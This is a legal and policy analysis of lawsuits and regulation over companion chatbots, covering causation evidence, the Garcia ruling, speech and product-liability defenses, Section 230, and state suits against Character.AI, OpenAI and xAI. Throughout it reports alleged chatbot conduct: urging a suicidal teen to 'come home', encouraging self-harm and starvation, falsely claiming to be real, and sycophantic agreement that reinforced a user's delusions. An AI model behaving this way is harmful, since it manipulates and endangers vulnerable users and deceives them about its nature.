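In Kirk and colleagues' study, attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, and the friendliest version put people off somewhat. This doesn't show that an extreme companion such as Ani is safer, because the study recruited a cross-section of the public, and people who choose Ani may respond differently.

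This result is good evidence for the critics' claim that design creates attachment. It does not support the further claim that attachment lowers well-being, at least within a month. It also does not test permissiveness, because the researchers changed the chatbot's warmth, not what it would refuse. Flattery is distinct from both warmth and permissiveness. Peart and colleagues cite a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, in which people given a deliberately flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

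Comparing existing products can't establish whether permissiveness causes harm. Character.AI gave harmful replies more than twice as often as Replika in Juneja and Lomidze's tests, but the two run on different models with different filters, and Character.AI is not obviously the more permissive. Comparing Grok's users with ChatGPT's wouldn't isolate the effect of permissiveness either, because people who seek out a permissive companion may already be lonelier or more reckless.

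When a company tightens its chatbot's rules, as Replika did in 2023, users may feel worse the following week because losing a companion is upsetting in itself. Their distress would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the old version had been good for them.

### Causation in science and in court

Even a perfect experiment would show only an average difference between groups, but a court has to decide what happened to one person. Suppose a man with a history of depression loses his job, starts drinking heavily and spends weeks telling a chatbot that he is a burden. The chatbot agrees with him, and he dies by suicide. A scientist would ask whether suicide is more common among people like him who use such a chatbot than among those who don't.

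An American court would usually ask whether he would have lived if the company had acted properly. Courts in some states ask instead whether the company's conduct was a substantial factor in his death. Under either test, his family would only have to show that the company more likely than not caused his death, and they could succeed even if the illness, the job loss and the drinking were also necessary causes.

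Population studies can matter in a lawsuit over an individual death, but they can't establish whether the product caused that death. Suppose that a chatbot raised the risk of suicide by half, so that three users died for every two who would have died anyway. Only one death in three would be due to the chatbot, and nobody could tell from the statistics which one. For this reason, when a claim rests on statistics alone, some courts have looked for at least a doubling of the risk, the point at which half of the deaths among users are due to the product.

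Families suing chatbot companies often have a transcript, a kind of record that victims of a toxic chemical lack. It may show that the chatbot discouraged a user from telling his parents, or that he changed his mind after a particular reply. A family could therefore win without any population study. A transcript can also mislead, because it leaves out anything the user didn't type, such as an argument he had at dinner.

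Both sides can use the man's earlier illness in their arguments. The company can argue that he would have died anyway. The family can answer that the law generally holds a wrongdoer responsible for the full injury to a fragile person, even if a healthier person would not have been hurt. If he had told the chatbot about his depression, the danger would also have been easier to foresee.

A company is liable in negligence only for foreseeable harm, meaning the kinds of harm that a reasonable company should have expected. Individual suicides are very hard to predict. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88 percent of them to be at low or no immediate risk. If trained staff can't identify who will die by suicide, it seems harsh to expect a chatbot to.

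But a company can know that some of its users are in danger without knowing which ones. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over 1.2 million people. A company with figures like these can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee suicidal users, although a family suing it would still have to show that the company handled the risk carelessly.

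The last obstacle is the user's own act. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate choice that broke the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They made exceptions when the defendant had caused a mental state in which the person couldn't resist the impulse, or when the defendant, such as a hospital or jailer, had a duty to prevent the death. Many courts now put more weight on whether the suicide was foreseeable. The maker of a companion chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either exception. It doesn't have custody of the user, but it may have encouraged the user to confide in the chatbot and rely on it.

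Scientific evidence can't resolve this objection. Even if an experiment proved that a chatbot increases suicidal thoughts, a judge could still rule that the person who took the final act is legally responsible for it.

### A study that could settle the matter

The most direct test would compare two versions of one companion chatbot, one permissive and one restrictive, that have the same model, voice and memory and differ only in what they refuse. Researchers would recruit adults who already use companion chatbots, exclude anyone in immediate danger and randomly assign the rest to one version. Within each group, half would also get the features that critics blame for attachment, such as unprompted messages and pleas to stay. Today's products usually combine these features with sexual or dark content, and this design would let researchers separate their effects.

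The trial should last at least six months, and researchers independent of the company should announce in advance what they will measure. They should track loneliness, time with other people, sleep, dependence and thoughts of self-harm, as well as the comfort and enjoyment that restrictions might take away. They should still count anyone who quits or moves to another chatbot in their original group, because a restriction that drives people to a worse service hasn't protected them. If about 3,100 people completed the trial, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between the permissive and restrictive versions. Kirk and colleagues have shown that trials of roughly this size are practical.

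A randomized trial would not settle whether permissive chatbots raise the risk of suicide. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, a year-long trial would need roughly 170,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the risk. And no ethics board would let researchers test a more permissive chatbot on suicidal teenagers.

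Zuromski and colleagues propose following high-risk teenagers, for example after a hospital stay, with several short surveys a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to for support. Participants could also share their chatbot transcripts, so researchers could see whether suicidal thoughts tended to rise after particular kinds of conversation. This design would produce strong clues about cause but not proof, because a bad afternoon might lead to both the conversation and the thoughts.

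A company that has already decided to restrict its chatbot for minors could get much closer to showing whether permissive chatbots cause harm. It rarely has to switch everyone on the same day, so it could choose at random which teenagers move first and, with suitable consent and privacy protections, let outside researchers compare the two groups' hospital records for self-harm. Nobody would get a more permissive chatbot than they already had. OpenAI could have done this when it began moving teenagers to a restricted version of ChatGPT in August 2026. If hospital visits had fallen among those who moved first while the others were still waiting, the restrictions would have been the most likely reason.

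## Whether chatbot output is protected speech or part of a product

A family that proves a chatbot caused a death can still lose its case. The company can argue that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words, or that words aren't a product and so product liability law doesn't cover them.

Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered both the speech and product arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son Sewell. Her ruling of May 21, 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025) was the first ruling in the lawsuits that families had brought against Character.AI and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025).

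### What Garcia alleged

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss by Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, so she took Garcia's allegations as true. The case settled before Garcia had to prove them.

Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and came to feel he was in love with one of them, Daenerys Targaryen. Garcia alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone, quit the basketball team and wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without Daenerys. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media.

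In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys chatbot what it would say if he came home to her right now. The chatbot urged him to come, and he took his own life moments later.

Garcia also complained about how the company had built the app. It did not confirm users' ages or let them screen out indecent content. Its characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and displayed the dots that appear when someone is typing, and many insisted they were real people.

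### What Conway decided about speech

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive what its characters write. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman called this an interesting choice, since the company could have claimed its own right to publish. He pointed out that relying on users' rights let the company avoid calling itself a publisher, a label that might hurt it in a defamation case.

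Garcia replied that a company can't assert its customers' rights. Courts often agree, but they make exceptions for sellers. In 1976, the Supreme Court allowed a beer vendor to challenge a law that barred sales of weak beer to men under 21 but let women buy it at 18. Conway compared Character Technologies to that vendor and ruled that the company could assert its users' rights.

The company then had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, where the First Amendment applies. Conway wanted to know how they were similar, and found that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM is a large language model.)

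Conway took guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media moderation. Barrett wrote that when a company writes an algorithm to delete posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out a human decision to exclude a message. She wondered whether this would still be true if the company asked an AI tool to delete "hateful" posts and left it to determine which posts were hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the AI tool's choices, so she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

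Conway declined to decide whether chatbot output is speech before the two sides had gathered evidence, and the company could have raised the defense again later. Some people took her decision to mean that chatbots have no speech rights. Courthouse News, for example, reported that she had said large language models "are not speech". A news report on a First Amendment website run by Middle Tennessee State University correctly kept the words "at this stage" and mentioned her ruling on users' rights. Conway wrote in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights, but nobody in the case had claimed that it was.

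The ruling still hurt the company, which had hoped the First Amendment would end the case before anyone examined the evidence. But other judges don't have to follow it, because it came from a federal trial judge.

### Defects in the app and ideas expressed in it

Character Technologies also argued that it provided a service, not a product. Courts generally don't treat words, images or ideas as products. Conway cited a case in which a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son. The court rejected the product claim because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. However, a Florida court had accepted that the Lyft app was a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver. The plaintiff alleged that the app had distracted the driver, a claim unrelated to any ideas in the app.

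Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." She reasoned that even if the conversations had harmed Sewell, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

Some of the flaws Garcia alleged are much easier than others to separate from what the characters wrote:

| Alleged flaw | How Conway classed it | Could the company fix it without changing what characters write? |
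|---|---|---|
| No check of users' ages | Design | Yes |
| No way to report problems | Design | Yes |
| No way to exclude indecent content | Design | Only for users who leave the filter off |
| Humanlike mannerisms | Design | Partly: it could remove the typing dots, but "Uhm" is text |
| Sexual conversations and remarks about suicide | Content | No |

Goldman calls Conway's distinction "illusory", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also thinks a developer's design choices are part of its expression. He is persuasive about mannerisms, since a novelist who gives a character a stutter is making a choice about expression. He is less convincing about age checks, which a company can add without changing what the chatbot says.

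Goldman also argued that an app couldn't be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment prohibited the government from requiring age checks online. About a month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material. His objection is now much weaker for an erotic companion, though it may still apply to a general chatbot.

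Permissiveness is especially hard to classify because a company's choice of what its chatbot will refuse is a design decision about content. A parent who objects to a chatbot's sexual role play with a 14-year-old can base the claim on the missing age check. An adult who says a chatbot's bleak philosophy harmed him can't make that argument, because his complaint is about the ideas.

Garcia's negligence claim depended less on whether the app was a product. Conway accepted that the company did not have custody of Sewell in the way a hospital has custody of a patient. But she found that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, and that it could control that risk. If Garcia's allegations were true, the company therefore owed a duty to take precautions.

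### FIRE's objections and the replies

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal, and FIRE (2025) filed a brief supporting the request. Two digital rights groups, CDT and EFF, also supported it in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

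FIRE argued that arranging words into a message is speech, whatever technology is used. In its view, the rights belong to people, not the software. Developers choose the training material and adjust the model until it answers as they want, and users shape the conversation with every message. FIRE compared Sewell's conversations to an interactive *Game of Thrones* story, or a chat with an actor dressed as one of the characters, and thought Conway would surely protect either.

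TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued the opposite in its own brief. The clinic said a model's output lacks human intent because the model generates text by applying statistical methods to its training data. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, told Bloomberg Government that a chatbot gets some rough parameters and then "it's on its own".

Bergman's argument creates a problem for the families, because a company that controls its chatbot looks more responsible for the harm but also more like an author. FIRE quoted Garcia's own complaint, which alleges that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" every character. FIRE's argument creates a problem for companies too, because the more a chatbot's words express the developer's choices, the harder it is to blame those words on somebody else.

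FIRE also warned that if generated text had no protection, governments could forbid chatbots to criticize officials, or make them leave the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, out of a student's research. This is a powerful argument against holding that chatbot output is never speech, but it doesn't show that the First Amendment should defeat all of Garcia's claims. A court could strike down a ban on criticizing officials and still let a jury decide whether an app for teenagers should have checked its users' ages.

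FIRE also pointed out that people have sued AI companies for defamation over false statements by chatbots, and that a false statement can't be defamatory unless it is speech. But defamation law also shows that speakers can be liable for what they say. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Government that calling something speech "doesn't mean it's not also incitement or threats or sexual exploitation".

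FIRE's best precedents are cases in which people blamed books, songs or television for a death or a crime. Courts have mostly rejected such claims for decades, partly because liability would lead broadcasters and publishers to avoid anything controversial. In 1979, for example, a Florida court refused to hold television networks liable to a boy who said an addiction to televised violence had led him to commit violence himself.

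A television network sends everyone the same program, whereas a companion chatbot writes to one person, who may have just told it that he wants to die. Eugene Volokh of Stanford's Hoover Institution doubts that emotional manipulation makes chatbots different, since great literature manipulates people too. He noted that *Romeo and Juliet* romanticizes teenage suicide and said a jury shouldn't decide whether that was reasonable. His example works well against a claim that a chatbot's story was too dark, but it is less persuasive when a chatbot has evidence that a particular boy is in danger and asks him to come to it, because a play doesn't respond to individual readers.

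### Why Section 230 fits generated text poorly

Section 230 offers companies another possible defense, but only for content that someone else supplied. The law treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as a provider of it. A company that partly creates a harmful message therefore can't use this defense just because a user helped create it.

If a user asks a chatbot to quote a newspaper article and the quotation is libelous, the chatbot's company can reasonably argue that the newspaper supplied the words. That argument is much weaker if the chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person. It is also hard to name anyone outside the company who supplied the words when a companion chatbot begs a user to stay.

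Character.AI's user-made characters are a harder case. If a creator writes a cruel greeting and the app displays it word for word, the company looks much like the host of a forum. But the model writes the replies that follow. Garcia alleged that custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. If so, Section 230 should offer little protection for the rest of the conversation.

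A company could answer that its model only rearranges what users and the writers of its training data supplied, but that argument would also cover most human authors. During oral argument in a 2023 Supreme Court case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes new text goes beyond selecting other people's content and so would not be protected. His remark is not binding.

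The *Garcia* defendants relied on the First Amendment and their product argument rather than Section 230. In October 2025, Bloomberg Government reported that nobody had yet invoked Section 230 in the chatbot cases. OpenAI did so the next month, in its response to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager. No appeals court appears to have decided whether the law covers text that a chatbot composes. OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025, but under ordinary defamation law rather than Section 230.

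The first appellate ruling could influence many later cases. According to FIRE's brief, a single appeals court read Section 230 as a broad immunity in *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997, and hundreds of courts then adopted its reasoning.

### Weighing an age check against what adults lose

If a chatbot is a product, a jury may have to decide whether its permissiveness is a defect. In many states, the jury applies a risk-utility test, which compares the benefits of a safer design with its costs. For example, if a companion app offered sexual role play without checking ages, the jury might compare the benefits of adding age checks with the costs.

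If an age check cost the company $2 million a year and prevented $4 million of harm to minors, those figures alone would make the app defective without one. But some adults would leave rather than show ID, and the check would mistake others for children. If the use these adults lost was worth $3 million to them, the total cost would be $5 million, more than the harm prevented.

| Invented example | Cost to the company | Adults' lost use | Total cost | Harm prevented | Defective without the check? |
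|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' losses ignored | $2 million | Not counted | $2 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Adults' losses counted | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million | $4 million | No |
| Check only before sexual role play | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million | Yes |

The last row is based on the assumption that nearly all the harm comes from the sexual role play, so a narrower check prevents just as much of it while bothering fewer adults. A plaintiff's most useful evidence is therefore often evidence of a cheaper or narrower safeguard. A company that wants to defend a permissive design should show that adults value it and that no narrower safeguard would work.

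Real juries don't have such precise figures, and adults' losses are particularly uncertain. Someone who spends seven hours a day with a companion chatbot may value it highly or may wish he could stop. Some states, including California, also let a plaintiff win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under that test, the jury doesn't have to weigh adults' losses.

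The free speech problem also arises here, and Volokh's objection to letting juries judge literature is much stronger when the safeguard is refusing to discuss a topic than when it is an age check. Jurors evaluating an age check have to estimate how much trouble it causes adults, but to decide whether a chatbot should refuse to discuss suicide, they would have to put a value on the discussion itself, including its value to novelists, worried parents and people in distress.

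### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their suit against OpenAI in San Francisco, his parents allege that the company's guidelines once required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to keep talking to users who raised the subject. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and instructed ChatGPT to take care in risky situations instead.

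OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam broke its terms by getting around safeguards and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It could also argue that a flat refusal can leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. If the written rules changed as the Raines allege, those rules would help the parents show that OpenAI considered the risk and made a choice. They would also help OpenAI argue that ChatGPT's answers express human decisions, the link Conway found missing in *Garcia*.

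More families have since sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers five new private complaints against the company and eight from states. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits in San Francisco on October 16, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

Mathias's father believes ChatGPT convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, he said that the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a good life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If he is right, the harm came partly from a philosophical idea, and under Conway's distinction ideas are the weakest basis for a product claim. The family's case would be stronger if the transcripts also showed that ChatGPT missed signs of danger. On December 1, 2026, KQED reported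 that the families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

A federal lawsuit in California concerns a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions, including those about her. OpenAI can argue that the estate objects to what ChatGPT told him. The estate has a good answer if it can prove that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to agree with users whatever they believed. A tendency to agree with everyone doesn't favor any idea, so a court could more easily treat it as a product defect.

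OpenAI also faces a suit in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow responded that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

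Her case may depend more on foreseeability than on free speech. If the gunman asked only ordinary questions about guns and campus schedules, OpenAI would have a strong defense, because many harmless people ask the same things. Its defense would be weaker if he had told ChatGPT what he meant to do.

### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban

Minnesota has tried to regulate what AI tools can produce without waiting for a jury to find them defective. A law that took effect on August 1, 2026, bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Violations carry penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages.

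xAI sued on July 27, calling the law an overbroad restriction on speech because of its content. The US Justice Department filed in support of the company, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Minnesota answered that it had acted against a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material made with tools like Grok Imagine. xAI says Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people.

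Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, first on July 31 and again on September 4. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* summarizes his reasons: xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law, it had not shown irreparable harm, and the public interest "steeply" favored the state. Frank did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes.

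xAI appealed the same day and soon got what it wanted. On October 2 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the appeal continues. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The order is a good sign for xAI, but the judges haven't ruled that the law is unconstitutional.

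In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) describes the Minnesota ban as a strict-liability law, which a company can break without knowing about the image or being careless. He thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind the First Amendment requires before a state can hold an AI company liable.

The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Smith v. California* (1959). It threw out a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law didn't require him to know what was in it. Booksellers who could be punished for any obscene book on their shelves would stock only the books they had inspected, and customers would lose access to lawful books too. xAI could argue that it would likewise have to block many lawful images to be sure of stopping the illegal ones. Minnesota could respond that xAI's system makes each image and can examine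 it before releasing it, whereas a bookseller can't read everything in the shop.

### Which appeal could settle the question

The Minnesota appeal matters most for the free speech question. If the Eighth Circuit holds that a state must prove an AI company knew of a risk or ignored it, companies will also use that ruling against strict product liability claims, which, like the Minnesota law, don't require proof of carelessness. If the court upholds the law, families suing chatbot companies can cite an appellate decision against the First Amendment defense.

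The appeal might not reach the First Amendment, because the judges could agree with Frank that xAI waited too long. Even if they did reach it, their ruling would bind federal courts in only seven states, and a court could easily distinguish a fake nude of a real woman from a conversation with a fictional persona. Only the Supreme Court can settle the First Amendment question, or the meaning of Section 230, for the whole country.

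Whether a chatbot is a product is generally a matter of state law, so the U.S. Supreme Court can't settle the question, and each state's highest court can give its own answer. The San Francisco cases against OpenAI could eventually bring the issue to the California Supreme Court.

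## Consumer protection actions by states and federal regulators

A state that sues a chatbot company over its advertising can avoid much of the argument over whether a chatbot is a product and whether its output is protected speech. Consumer protection statutes cover services as well as goods, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. In 2026 state attorneys general used these statutes in at least eleven lawsuits against the companies behind Character.AI and ChatGPT.

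Consumer protection statutes work best against companies that promise safety. They are harder to use against a company that openly sells an "unhinged" chatbot, because its customers get what it advertised.

### What a state has to prove

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes a test under which a company can deceive reasonable customers through omissions as well as statements. The state generally doesn't have to show that any customer believed the company's claim.

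State and federal regulators have a strong deception case against a company that advertises a companion chatbot as "safe for teens" when it knows otherwise. That case would be much weaker if the company had advertised the same chatbot as "filthy, cruel and for adults only".

The state could still argue that selling the chatbot was unfair. But the federal test excludes injuries that consumers can reasonably avoid, and an adult can avoid a cruel chatbot by not buying it. Adults who do buy it may also enjoy using it. The mixed research on companion chatbots matters more here than in a deception case, because the state has to prove injury and weigh it against the comfort users report.

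Some states also use an older, looser test. Florida courts ask whether a practice offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". A state could use the word "immoral" against a seller of erotic or violent role play, but the word also makes it easier for a judge to punish a product for being distasteful. Congress limited this risk at the federal level in 1994 by writing the stricter test into law and barring the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from relying mainly on public policy.

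A state has a much better unfairness case when children use the product. A 13-year-old is poorly placed to judge the risks of a sexual companion, and her parents may not know she has one. Age ratings can also support a deception claim. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October treat its app's 12+ and 13+ ratings as part of a false impression of safety. By the same reasoning, a state could object to xAI launching Ani in an app rated "Teen" or 12+, even if the company was frank about Ani.

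Companies that offer permissive chatbots also make promises about safeguards. In January 2026, xAI announced a block on sexualized edits. A state could call that announcement deceptive if the company had reason to know the block was failing. The misled consumers might include people who left their photographs on X because they believed the announcement.

Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, since states then have fewer claims to prove false. A company might drop its safety slogans instead of making its chatbot safer. That would protect it only partly, however, because states can also sue over dangers it failed to mention.

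### Kentucky v. Character Technologies

On January 8, 2026, Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Attorney General Russell Coleman sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. He did not sue Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired both men in 2024.

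The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls Character.AI "a defective and unreasonably dangerous product", but none of its five counts is a product liability claim:

1. Unfair and deceptive practices, mainly telling the public that Character.AI was safe and suitable for children.
2. Unfair collection of children's data, which the company allegedly used to improve its model and earn subscription revenue.
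3. Violation of a state data protection law that had taken effect a week earlier and that requires parental consent for children under 13.
4. Violation of other state privacy laws and the Kentucky constitution.
5. Unjust enrichment, a claim that the company should give up profits it made unlawfully.

The second, third and fourth counts depend very little on what the company advertised or what its chatbots wrote. A state could bring similar claims against the maker of an openly permissive chatbot if that company collected children's data in the same way.

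Kentucky supports its deception claim with reassuring statements made over several years. In January 2023, Shazeer predicted that the chatbots would be very helpful to people who were "lonely or depressed". By early 2024, the company stated on its website that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". In October 2025, its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, spoke of the need to keep building "the safest AI platform on the planet for entertainment purposes".

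Some of these statements are weak evidence. Anand's remark sounds like a vague boast, which courts usually excuse on the theory that reasonable customers don't rely on such claims. The company can also argue that "should never" describes a goal.

Kentucky may have a stronger case on omissions. It alleges that Character.AI never disclosed that its chatbots would assure users they were real, that it had no effective age checks, or that its parental controls were largely useless. The controls Character.AI added in March 2025 showed parents how long a child spent with each character but not what they discussed. According to press coverage that Kentucky cites, a child could get around the controls by changing the email address on the account.

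Kentucky redacted parts of the complaint because they drew on documents the company had supplied in confidence during the state's investigation. On October 7, Coleman filed an unredacted version. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes the newly public passages, which concern events in 2025. When a user felt bad about their appearance, one chatbot allegedly insulted them and recommended starvation. Another allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm.

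A third user emailed the company's help center in March 2025 to report a chatbot that had called them "just a kid who have mental illness" and urged them to kill themselves. The help center sent an automated reply promising to look into it.

This email may help Kentucky more than the other two conversations, because it shows that someone had told the company about the problem. Kentucky can collect penalties only for willful violations, and the company would find it harder to defend safety claims it made after the email as honest mistakes. Still, the service is so large that nobody senior may have read it.

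Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear, so the users may have steered the chatbots toward these replies. The complaint doesn't give every user's age, though it alleges that some were children. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reports that he tried to reproduce the behavior that October and couldn't. One reporter's test is slight evidence that the product has improved, and it doesn't show how the chatbots behaved in 2025.

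Character.AI said in response to the original complaint that it was reviewing the allegations and that users' safety was its "highest priority". It also said it had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chats for American users under 18, according to LegalReader. Kentucky alleges that children can still get into those chats by entering a false birthdate. Character.AI did not immediately comment on the unredacted passages. Google's spokesman told Reuters that Google had played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

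Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each willful violation, the most its statute allows. The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. Twenty false statements would cost the company $40,000, a trivial amount. If the court instead counted each Kentuckian who was misled, a hypothetical 50,000 people would bring the total to $100 million.

The state also wants the company's unlawful profits and a permanent injunction, each breach of which could cost up to $25,000. The injunction might protect children more than the penalties would. In the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of 40 attorneys general warns that the limits on minors are voluntary and that a future owner could reverse them.

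### A clue from the TikTok case

No ruling on Kentucky's claims against Character.AI had appeared by early December, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). Kentucky had already sued TikTok under the same consumer protection act. In February 2026, the Scott Circuit Court allowed that case to continue in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

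Judge Kathryn Gabhart accepted the deception claim because the state had identified specific public statements, explained why they were misleading and alleged that internal documents showed TikTok knew. She found the unfairness claim sufficient for now because the state alleged a substantial injury to young users that was not outweighed by benefits. She also rejected TikTok's Section 230 and First Amendment defenses at that stage.

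Her ruling is encouraging for Kentucky's deception claim against Character.AI, which is similar to the one against TikTok. It helps less with the unfairness claim. Gabhart stressed that the TikTok case did not depend on the contents of any particular video, whereas the Character.AI case relies heavily on what the chatbots wrote. The company can therefore argue that the state wants to punish speech. The judge in the Character.AI case also doesn't have to follow another trial judge's ruling.

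### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, becoming the first state to sue the company (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its assurances to parents, then alleges that ChatGPT has aided mass shooters, encouraged suicide and made minors dependent on a tool that pretends to feel compassion.

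Florida also objects to how ChatGPT's abilities were advertised. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm. The state alleges that the advertisements didn't disclose that the chatbot makes mistakes. This claim has little to do with permissiveness, but it may be easier to prove than a claim that ChatGPT caused a death.

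Florida applies several legal theories to much the same conduct. The state calls it deceptive, unfair and unconscionable. Under Florida law, unconscionability requires both a lack of meaningful choice and unreasonable terms. Florida also accuses OpenAI of breaking a federal children's privacy law, which requires verifiable parental consent before a company knowingly collects data from a child under 13. If a judge finds OpenAI's safety statements too vague to be false, Florida can still pursue the other theories.

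Florida alleges that ChatGPT deceives users by writing "I" and using emotional language, because this suggests that it has human characteristics. This theory could apply to almost every companion chatbot, but few adults who know they are using software would take "I" as proof of a person. Kentucky's version of the claim is stronger because the state alleges that Character.AI's characters told children and other users that they were real. However, Character.AI can point out that its website described the characters as "good at pretending to be real".

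Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Its statute treats a violation as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew.

On June 12, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the subpoena demanded records on advertising, user engagement, health data, sycophancy and the treatment of minors and older people. A subpoena doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the states' concerns seriously, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

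Attorneys general from eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in their own state's courts, but they share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. They seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

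According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. As evidence that the company's public image was false, the states cite its largely abandoned nonprofit status and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They also argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent. Montana adds privacy claims, and Iowa adds a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

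OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. If those protections work, they could help OpenAI argue against an injunction, but they wouldn't make earlier safety claims true.

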